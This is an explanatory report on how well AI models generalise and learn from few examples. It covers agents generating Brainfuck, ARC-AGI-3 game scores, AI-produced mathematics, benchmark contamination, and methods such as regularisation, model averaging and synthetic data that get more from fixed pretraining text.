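The two strongest agents, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that printed 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse parts that worked. Nobody had suggested this method. When the researchers banned it, Opus 4.6 dropped from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Generating the code from JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well, so the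 agents needed a familiar language, but it didn't have to be Python.

Whether this counts as generalising depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to deliver a working Brainfuck program, the agents succeeded at something they had probably seen few examples of. They also had to understand Brainfuck's rules, because a generator that got them wrong would print broken code. Human programmers do much the same when they write compilers. If the task is to write Brainfuck directly, the ban shows that the agents are poor at it. They made the problem more like their training data instead of getting better at the unfamiliar part. That skill is useful only where a familiar tool can produce the unfamiliar output, so it would help much less with running a meeting at a company whose habits the model doesn't know.

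The experiment also bears on Patel's question about teaching. Sharma and colleagues gave the weaker agents written advice to use a generator, build reusable parts and test them. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without the advice. It solved 64 when it also got a small library of working helper code that contained no solved problems. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library, while Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. A good human programmer could probably act on the written advice, though the researchers did not test any.

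### Unfamiliar games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with eight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on twelve grid games whose rules the player had to discover. The models received each position as text, along with some general hints about how such games work. They took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. Conventional game-learning systems, including EfficientZero V2, needed orders of magnitude more.

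However, people solved 75% of the levels while the models solved between 11% and 65%, and counting steps to the first win leaves out every level a model never won. The models also gained less from winning a level. People needed a median of 32 steps to win it again, while the models needed 45 to 88. Some of the smaller models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after noting a shorter one, but larger models did this less.

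ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of Chollet's tests, gives the player even less to go on. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and no statement of the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) sets out the scoring. If a fairly good human tester finished a level in h actions and the model took a, the model's score for that level is

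(h/a)²

with a small cap on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels the introductory one is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model that finished only that level, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%.

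| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports the November scores on the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The other two November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup. Fable's score there is too far above 79% to be from the standard one.

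The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with both settings on. Without them, the model had to work out the game again at every move, so some of its apparent inability to learn was forgetting caused by the test setup.

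ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The organisation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. Astra kept track of the rules in a compact algebraic notation of its own.

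When ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the ones used for the official scores, so even 70% is probably well above average. But the score counts only actions, and a model can think for any length of time between them. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

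The way a model receives the board may also matter. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms. With the board as a raw table of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With an image, it needed 12 to 24. When it also had a description of the layout and could run code, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for a person. This was a single trial on one level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues instead that perception is not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers added hand-built software around it without changing the input format. But that software may have helped the model to read the board as well as to plan.

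Some models still lag on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to explore a new game. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 2.55% on it, according to ARC Prize. The same model scored 96.5% on the first version of the ARC tests and 81.7% on the second. In both of those, the player infers a rule from a few fixed examples, so skill at static puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee skill at exploration.

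In small games with fixed rules, then, the best models no longer generalise dramatically worse than people. ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by Astra's symbolic notes. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the main question is how robust the ability is, and he expects problems on open-ended tasks.

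### New mathematics

The mathematics AI systems produced in 2026 shows how original a model's work can be in a field that its training data covers well. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Its successor scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

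In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mowshowitz says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

These results count against Sutskever's comparison of models to a student who practised for 10,000 hours. He expected that kind of preparation to transfer poorly, but models went from contest problems to research within a year or so. They also did more than repeat what the field already believed. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Many researchers had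 expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that followed the majority opinion in its training data would have got it wrong.

Their implications for unfamiliar fields are less clear. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models can automate a domain if they already know enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions. A new proof may also consist of known techniques in a new order, and no one has measured how much these proofs differ from the training data. Human mathematicians mostly combine known techniques too, so this doesn't make the work less original, but a model that does it very well could still struggle in a trade that few people have written about.

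The results also tell us little about sample efficiency, because these models have trained on far more mathematics than any mathematician could read.

### What the model has already seen

Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't estimate the distance d(P, Q) in Ben-David's bound or be sure that a task is out of distribution.

Models can become familiar with the kind of puzzle a test uses even when its questions are private. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on an earlier version of ARC, it gave the model grids of numbers without naming the test. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours used in ARC puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that ARC data was well represented in training. It adds that a developer could also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results until the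 private questions are mostly familiar.

To make it harder to train for the test, ARC-AGI-3's designers gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones. But they can only make games that differ from the material they know about. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 argues that a developer now needs only a description of the test to train for it. Anthropic has not explained why Opus 5 did so much better than earlier models, and The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible reasons.

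ARC Prize's public contest shows how much deliberate preparation can raise scores. Entrants must run their systems offline on a single graphics processor. According to Banwait, the winner of the first milestone scored 1.21% on the hidden games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the final winner scored 72.56% in December. These teams built their systems for ARC-AGI-3, so the improvement reflects their ingenuity as well as any general ability in the models. Nobody outside the large laboratories knows how much similar work went into the laboratories' own scores.

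Researchers can also look for tasks newer than the model. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol beating a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training cutoff. But the original *Slay the Spire* came out years earlier, and people have written a great deal about it.

A new programming language raises the same difficulty. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, tested three models on Cangjie, which Huawei released in June 2024 and which has very little public code. With no help, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 3% of the code-writing problems, Qwen3-Max 8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45%. Claude may have generalised better from similar languages, or it may have seen more Cangjie, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

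Experiments that fix the training data in advance, such as the controlled tests of what RL transfers, avoid this problem, but they use much smaller models. For the leading systems, asking how far a task is from the training data is more useful than asking whether it is inside or outside that data. shash42 also treats generalisation as a spectrum, and thinks Sutskever probably meant that what people want varies and changes too much for developers to train for all of it.

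### One weakness or two

A learning curve helps to show how the two weaknesses relate. Take a new task, and let e(m) be a learner's error after m examples of it. The error before the first example, e(0), measures OOD generalisation if the task really is unlike the training data. The slope of the curve after that shows how efficiently the learner uses examples. Real curves have many shapes, but suppose that the error halves every k examples:

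e(m) = e(0) × 2^(−m/k)

N(ε), the number of examples needed to reach a target error ε, is then

N(ε) = k × log₂(e(0)/ε)

It depends on both the starting error and the slope. The table compares two imaginary learners.

| Examples of the new task | Error of a fast learner with a poor start (k = 10) | Error of a slow learner with a good start (k = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 16% |
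| 30 | 10% | 10% |
| 60 | 1% | 5% |

Both learners need 30 examples to reach an error of 10%, so that number alone doesn't distinguish them. The slow learner is like an office assistant built on a model that can't update its weights and keeps few notes. It writes a decent report on its first day and makes nearly the same mistakes two months later. The fast learner is closer to what Sutskever hopes to build, a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

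Some people treat poor sample efficiency and poor generalisation as the same weakness. A learner that works out a rule from ten examples and applies it to an eleventh has generalised, so a learner that generalises better needs fewer examples. The terms also get mixed up in practice. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, an interviewee from ARC Prize attributes people's lead on unfamiliar puzzles to sample efficiency, where Sutskever would attribute it to generalisation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. But an ARC-AGI-3 score may not distinguish the two abilities, since a player who guesses the rules of a game at sight could get the same score as one who works them out with a few quick experiments.

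The Cangjie results suggest that the two weaknesses are not identical, because a model that starts with a better score does not always improve faster. Shen and colleagues also let the models search the language's documentation and run code, for up to 15 turns per problem. DeepSeek's score rose from 3% to 63%, Qwen's from 8% to 74% and Claude's from 45% to 82%. Although the models started far apart, the help removed similar shares of their errors, with reductions of 62% for DeepSeek, 71% for Qwen and 67% for Claude. This evidence is only suggestive, since it covers three models and one language, and reading a manual is not quite the same as seeing examples.

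Tom Cunningham, an economist whom the research organisation Forethought cites on this question, considers the two weaknesses intertwined. The card game shows why they might be. Suppose a player thinks that any of 1,024 trump rules could be in force, and each hand eliminates half of the remaining wrong ones. She needs about ten hands to find the right rule. If experience with other games has already cut the list to eight, she needs only about three hands, and her first guess is more likely to be right. A better prior has therefore improved both her first guess and the number of hands she needs. Now suppose that she starts with all 1,024 rules but each hand eliminates only a tenth of the remaining wrong ones. Her first guess is as good as in the first case, but she needs about 66 hands instead of ten.

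A better start therefore usually reduces the number of examples a learner needs, but learning more from each example of a new task doesn't improve the first attempt at it. Over a whole training run, sample efficiency can also improve the start, because an algorithm that learned more from each page of pre-training text could give the trained network a better prior for every later task.

The tests on obscure languages are consistent with this. Sharma and colleagues varied how many times an agent could run its code on each problem, from three to unlimited. Extra runs helped Opus 4.6 but barely helped Haiku 4.5, so the agent that started out worse also learned less from feedback. Overall, the evidence favours Cunningham's view. The two weaknesses often occur together and probably share some causes, but a developer could reduce one while much of the other remained.

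Another objection is that people do things nobody has done before. No one had an example of a moon landing before 1969, so sample efficiency seems an odd explanation for human ability. But a task with no examples tests e(0) on the learning curve, which is OOD generalisation. People also learn a lot during large new projects. The astronauts practised in simulators, and the engineers learned from each earlier flight.

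The objection does reveal that the curve leaves out thinking time. A mathematician who proves an open conjecture has no example of that proof, but she may have thought about it for years. Models can also reason for longer before they act. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at its highest, although it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off. A learner's error on a new task depends on how much computation it uses as well as how many examples it has seen, and a model can sometimes make up for missing examples by thinking for longer.

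## Training methods that get more from a fixed amount of text

Developers have mostly coped with poor sample efficiency by collecting more text, which is getting harder. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows about 3% a year while pre-training computation grows fourfold a year. At those rates, five years would bring 16% more text and about a thousand times more computation. Several research groups have therefore studied how much a model can learn from a fixed body of text when computation is plentiful. The largest savings in text they report are between 5 and 17.5 times, far smaller than the data gap of a thousand to a million times.

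### Why repetition stops helping

The simplest way to use spare computation is to train on the same text again. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes are worth nearly as much as fresh text, and that later passes add less and less. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) gives a simplified version of their formula, in which the k-th pass over n tokens is worth n × δ^(k−1) fresh tokens, where δ is less than 1. The total for any number of passes stays below n/(1 − δ), so if δ were 0.9, a billion tokens could never be worth more than ten billion.

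On this formula extra passes eventually become useless, but they never do harm. In practice they do. The model starts to memorise particular documents, so its loss on them keeps falling while its loss on unseen text rises. This is overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 passes and added a penalty for it to the Chinchilla scaling law:

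L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with repeats and with parameters per unique token, so large models overfit sooner. More complex versions of the formula fit better because each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

This changes how a developer should divide a fixed budget between model size and passes over the data. For 500 million unique tokens, the best choice under the original Chinchilla law was a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten passes. Under the most detailed of the new formulas, it was a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model had a perplexity (the exponential of its loss) of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one.

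### Regularising, averaging and distilling

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation. Using ordinary methods, they reached a best loss of 3.75 on unseen text after tuning the model size and the number of passes over the data. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Their first change was to regularise much more strongly. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up, which makes memorising harder. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, but the best value for the larger models was 3.2. With that setting, loss fell steadily as the models grew:

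L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since a weight decay of 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

The next step was to train several models on the same text, with different random starting weights and document orders, and average their predictions. Three averaged models of 300 million parameters did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. An unlimited number of these models would reach a loss of 3.27, if each were trained for more passes and with less weight decay than is best for a single model. If model size were also unlimited, the loss would be 3.17. Averaging may help because text contains many overlapping clues to the next word and each model learns only some of them.

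Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues distilled eight models into one small one. They generated text from the eight models' averaged predictions, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that and real text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size and 3.32 for the eight together, so it kept 83% of the gain. Distilling a single model into a new one of the same design could also improve on the original.

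### Reading a saving off a curve

To turn a lower loss into a data saving, Kim and colleagues trained the ordinary method on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve through the best losses:

L(D) = A/D^α + E

If a new method reaches some loss with D tokens, and the ordinary method would need D′ tokens to match it, the saving is D′/D. For the loss of 3.17, the saving is 5.17, so the ordinary method would need about a billion tokens to match what the new method reaches with 200 million.

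Small differences in loss become large savings because the curve is so flat. Solving the formula for the two amounts of data gives

D′/D = ((L_old − E)/(L_new − E))^(1/α)

The fitted values of the irreducible loss, E, were around 1.92, and those of the exponent α were around 0.235. The new method cuts the reducible loss by about a third, from 1.83 to 1.25. Raising the ratio 1.83/1.25 to the power 1/0.235 gives about a fivefold saving.

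The 5.17-fold saving in data is an estimate for infinitely many infinitely large models. The best group that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75, and their best single model cut it by a factor of 2.09.

Kim and colleagues found the 17.5-fold saving on mathematics by direct comparison rather than from a curve. They took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already trained on general text and continued training it on mathematical web pages.

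| Further training | Average score on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8% |
| The same, eight models averaged | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

About half of the improvement over the original recipe came from better settings for a single model. The run on 73 billion tokens did not use those settings and might have scored higher with them. Anyone who would otherwise have used the original recipe would still get the saving, but averaging and repetition would probably save less compared with a well-tuned recipe.

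### Hundreds of passes

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, describe a way to produce a varied group of models with less computation than training each one from scratch. They tested it with a 1.8-billion-parameter model and 100 million tokens. They raise and lower the size of the training updates in cycles of two passes through the text, and save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. The large updates at the start of a cycle push the model away from its previous solution, and the small ones let it settle into a new one. After the first few cycles, each copy also learns to match the probabilities the previous copy gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the correct token alone.

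Mandal and colleagues use a small piece of held-out text to decide how much each copy of the model counts in the average. The copies with the lowest individual losses are often not the most useful, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The main run produced 128 copies over 256 passes, and a larger run used 960 passes. The main run needed only about 56 passes to match eight independently trained models that had used 256 passes between them.

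They measured savings against a reference curve from nanochat, an open-source program for training small language models. The figures in the top two rows below come from applying the same method to losses they report for ordinary training.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Saving against the nanochat curve |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| Four ordinary passes | 3.365 | 4.0 |
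| Eight independent models, 256 passes in total | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 passes | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, 960 passes | 2.987 | 12.9 |

One ordinary pass already counts as a 2.3-fold saving, so the 12.9 figure is partly due to a weaker baseline than the one used for the 5.17 figure. For the same number of passes, q0 saves about 1.2 times as much data as plain averaging.

The 16-fold figure is based on the average score on three question-answering tests instead of loss. It is less precise, because a one-percentage-point change in that average would move it to about 13 or 19, and the standard error on each test is about one point. Running the population also takes a lot of compute, because every copy has to process the prompt. Averaging 16 copies works almost as well as averaging 128, and distillation might reduce the compute further, but Mandal and colleagues did not try distillation.

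### Why averaging delays overfitting

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain why a group can keep learning from text that a single model has exhausted. Let S be one model's average squared error, and let C be the average product of two models' errors on the same input. C is high when the models make the same mistakes. The error of K averaged models is

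C + (S − C)/K

Averaging K models divides the part that differs between them by K but does not change the part they share. In the theory, S keeps growing late in training while C levels off.

Suppose further training raises S from 3 to 5 but lowers C from 1 to 0.9. A single model gets worse, since its error is S, but the error of 40 averaged models falls slightly, from 1.05 to 1.00. A large group can therefore train for longer before it overfits, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that its members should make more passes over the text than a single model would.

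The mathematics covers a simplified network that cannot learn its own features and has as many parameters as training examples. Small language models behaved similarly. On 10 to 100 million tokens, a single model's loss on unseen text was lowest after 9 to 14 passes through the data, and averaging several models made the best stopping point later. Four averaged models also beat one model of twice the width that used the same computation. These runs used no weight decay, which probably made averaging look better than it would have against a well-regularised model.

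### Artificial data

A developer can also add artificial data to the text. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, suggest that text teaches reasoning partly because a model has to infer hidden patterns from it, and that wordless data could teach the same thing. They fill a 12-by-12 grid with random symbols. A small network with random weights computes each cell's next symbol from the cell and its neighbours. Applying the network repeatedly gives a sequence of grids, which they cut into tokens. They discard sequences that a compression program can shrink to less than half their size, because those are too predictable. Every sequence follows a different rule, so the language model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids.

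Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million of these tokens before moving on to ordinary text. These models reached up to 6% lower perplexity than models that started on text, and matched those models' final results with up to 1.6 times fewer tokens. Starting on the artificial data even worked better than starting on 1.6 billion tokens of extra text.

In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced one of these results and got a 5.4% improvement. They then changed the range of random values used to initialise the token representations. That change alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the advantage of the artificial data disappeared. Lee and colleagues had run a check on starting weights, but had not tested this change.

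Stern and colleagues also compared methods using the same total computation, so training on artificial data left less computation for text. Under this constraint, none of the artificial data they tried, including sequences of nested brackets, lowered the loss on text. With only 100 million tokens of text available, repeated passes over real text did better. When they added training on artificial data without reducing the computation for text, it helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text but not with a billion.

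The models seem to forget what the artificial data taught them, since their loss on that data started rising as soon as they switched to text. Mixing a little of it into every batch prevented this but didn't clearly improve results on text. Larger models might still benefit, because Stern and colleagues' largest model had 881 million parameters, and Lee and colleagues found bigger gains at 3 billion than at 1.6 billion. But the benefit would have to remain when the models begin training from the better starting values.

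The evidence for synthetic documents is stronger. Ordinary pre-training treats each document separately, so it misses what related documents have in common. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find pairs of related documents in the training text, such as a research paper and code that implements it. They train a model to write the second document when given the first, then run it over the whole corpus to produce new documents. From a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, for example, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines.

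Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model. With 10 billion unique tokens and 200 billion tokens of training, the synthetic documents raised average accuracy on question-answering tests by 2.3 points compared with training on the real text 20 times. A model with 200 billion unique tokens gained 5.5 points, so the method recovered 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much text. With 50 billion unique tokens and a trillion tokens of training, it recovered 48% of the benefit of having almost ten times as much. In that larger run, 8.7% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real ones. Repetition stops working well long before 20 passes, and all the runs used the same training settings, so a strongly regularised baseline trained on repeated text might have been harder to beat.

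A separate model can also rewrite the training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents 32 times, which worked as well as having 1.48 times as much original data. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next, to make one very long document, worked as well as having 1.80 times as much. The Llama model had been trained on far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so some of the gain may come from that text.

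### Set against the data gap

Even if each saving applied in full to a frontier model, most of the gap would remain.

| Method | Unique text in the test | Reported saving | A thousandfold gap becomes | A millionfold gap becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long synthetic documents | 200 million tokens | 1.80 | 560 | 560,000 |
| Regularisation and averaging | 200 million tokens | 5.17 | 190 | 190,000 |
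| q0, by loss | 100 million tokens | 12.9 | 78 | 78,000 |
| q0, by test scores | 100 million tokens | 16 | 63 | 63,000 |
| Averaging, on mathematics | 4 billion tokens | 17.5 | 57 | 57,000 |

The q0 experiment used 100 million tokens of text, slightly less language than a child has encountered by age 13. After 960 passes over that text, the population correctly answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice school science test on which guessing would get about 25%. The child has also had 13 years of seeing and handling things, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the learning algorithm.

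Nobody knows whether the savings persist at frontier scale. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves have similar shapes for all their methods, so the saving would be the same at any amount of data. But those curves are based on corpora of at most 1.6 billion tokens, and a frontier corpus is at least 6,000 times as large. Stern and colleagues found that a gain can vanish between 100 million and a billion tokens.

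Cost is a further obstacle. The q0 model has 18 parameters for every unique token. At that ratio, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need a model with 180 trillion parameters, 36 times Patel's estimate for a frontier model, and the developer would have to train it for hundreds of passes over the corpus. Such methods are more practical in specialised fields, which have so little text that a developer can afford to repeat it many times. Even so, far less than 100 million tokens will have been written about a laboratory technique with a dozen practitioners.

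If savings of about fivefold multiplied, four or five of them would close a thousandfold gap and eight or nine a millionfold one. Some savings do combine. Regularisation alone gave a 2.29-fold saving, and averaging several models more than doubled it. The long synthetic documents still helped when Kim and colleagues averaged several models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that hiding random parts of the input lowers the loss even when weight decay and another common regulariser are already in use. But training a model on its own output did not add to the benefit of averaging, probably because both work in much the same way. Savings are likely to multiply only when the methods correct different faults, and there may not be many large faults left to correct.

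There is even less evidence on OOD generalisation. Nearly all the savings are measured by loss on unseen text of the same kind as the training text, which is E(P) in Ben-David's bound. The question-answering and mathematics tests differ somewhat from web pages, but the training text covers the same subjects. Theory also gives a reason for caution, because averaging models cannot remove a mistake they all make, such as learning "spades win" instead of "trumps win" in the card game.

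## How much past progress came from better data

Those methods hold the text fixed and change how a model learns from it. Developers have usually changed both the text and the learning method at once, so it is hard to tell which has done more for today's models. In an experiment published in September 2026, Patel tried to separate the two effects for pre-training. Patel estimated that between 2019 and 2025 better training text cut the computation needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

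### Seven recipes and seven corpora

The researchers chose one published model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the network's architecture, starting weights, optimiser and training settings. The first recipe is GPT-2's and the last is OLMo 2's. The first corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

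They trained each of the 49 pairings with 3.16 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. To see how scores grow with computation, they also trained models at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 operations, with at least three random seeds per point. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same corpus. Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so they compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

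The result for each change is a compute multiplier, the number of times less computation a new method needs to match an old one. The researchers take the old method's score at a budget C_old and find the smallest budget, C_new, at which the new method reaches it:

M = C_old / C_new

Suppose a model trained on the old corpus scores 40% at 10^19 operations, and one trained on the new corpus first reaches 40% at 8.3 × 10^17. The multiplier is then 12.

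| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Multiplier per year (one standard deviation either side) | Multiplier over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) | 3.7 |
| Corpus only | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) | 12.0 |
| The two rows above, multiplied | 1.88 | 44 |
| Recipe and corpus together, as measured | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | 15 |

The researchers say that 3.24 times more of the gain came from data, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Because multipliers compound, comparing their logarithms is fairer, and on that scale data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains combined.

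Newer corpora did not always give better results. Models trained on the Pile, which mixes 22 sources including medical papers, patents and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText. The researchers attributed this to the tests, which are written in ordinary web English. A test on patents might have reversed the order. Some of the gain from data therefore probably comes from a closer match between the training text and the test, which corresponds to a smaller distance d(P, Q) in Ben-David's bound.

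### Why the two gains don't multiply

A developer who adopted both the 2025 recipe and the 2025 corpus would need about 15 times less computation than in 2019. Multiplying the separate gains from the recipe and the corpus would predict 44 times less. The joint estimate ranges from 11 to 20 within one standard deviation, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the gap.

This is odd, because the recipe and the corpus hardly seem to interact. In the grid of 49 pairings, adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus explains 88% of the variation in scores. But additive effects on scores lead to multiplicative savings only if every pairing gains the same number of points from extra computation.

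Imagine that scores rise by s points for every tenfold increase in computation. An improvement worth p points at a fixed budget then has a multiplier of

M = 10^(p/s)

Suppose the new recipe adds 3 points, the new corpus adds 6, and s is 6 throughout. The multipliers are then 3.2 and 10. Together the changes add 9 points, for a multiplier of 32, which is the product of the two. If the new recipe and corpus together also make the curve steeper, with s equal to 8, they still lead by 9 points at the full budget, but the lead shrinks faster as the budget is cut, so the multiplier is only 13. To reduce a multiplier of 44 to 15, the combined curve would have to be about 40% steeper than the others.

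The researchers don't explain the shortfall. If steeper curves are the cause, the shortfall comes partly from measuring downwards from the old method's score. In the example, measuring how much more computation the *old* pairing would need to match the new one would give 32 again. Steeper curves would also mean that the lead grows in larger runs.

The two changes may also fix some of the same problems. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the model alone. Multiplying the individual gains implied a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but a network with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient.

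Because of the shortfall, data's share of the joint gain depends on which change is counted first. If the new recipe is counted first, it saves 3.7-fold and the new corpus accounts for the remaining 4.1-fold, or about half of the total on a logarithmic scale. If the corpus is counted first, it saves 12-fold and the recipe adds only 1.25-fold, so data's share is over nine-tenths.

### What the experiment misses at small scale

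A budget of 10^19 operations is enough to train a model with roughly 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens of text, following the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Frontier runs use millions of times more computation, and the balance between data and models could be different at that scale.

Better data could matter more or less for large models than the experiment found for small ones. The small models never ran out of OpenWebText, but a developer training on 10 trillion tokens would have to repeat it more than a thousand times, so the experiment captures almost none of the benefit of the newer corpora's larger size. On the other hand, the researchers suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb a lot of poor text along with the good. Strict filtering may even hurt them, since it leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat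 it dozens of times.

The researchers' most important caveat is that they don't think the main value of model research has been to reach the same score with less computation. Much of the research went into removing obstacles to larger runs, which fail in ways that small ones don't: the updates to the weights explode or vanish, the hardware runs out of memory, or training becomes impossibly slow. A technique that keeps a run of 10^25 operations from failing may do nothing at 10^19, and so get a multiplier of 1.

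Other innovations work at any size but save more compute in larger runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of four at 10^25.

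Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By contrast, the changes made to transformers after 2017 saved about the same proportion of computation at every size the researchers tested.

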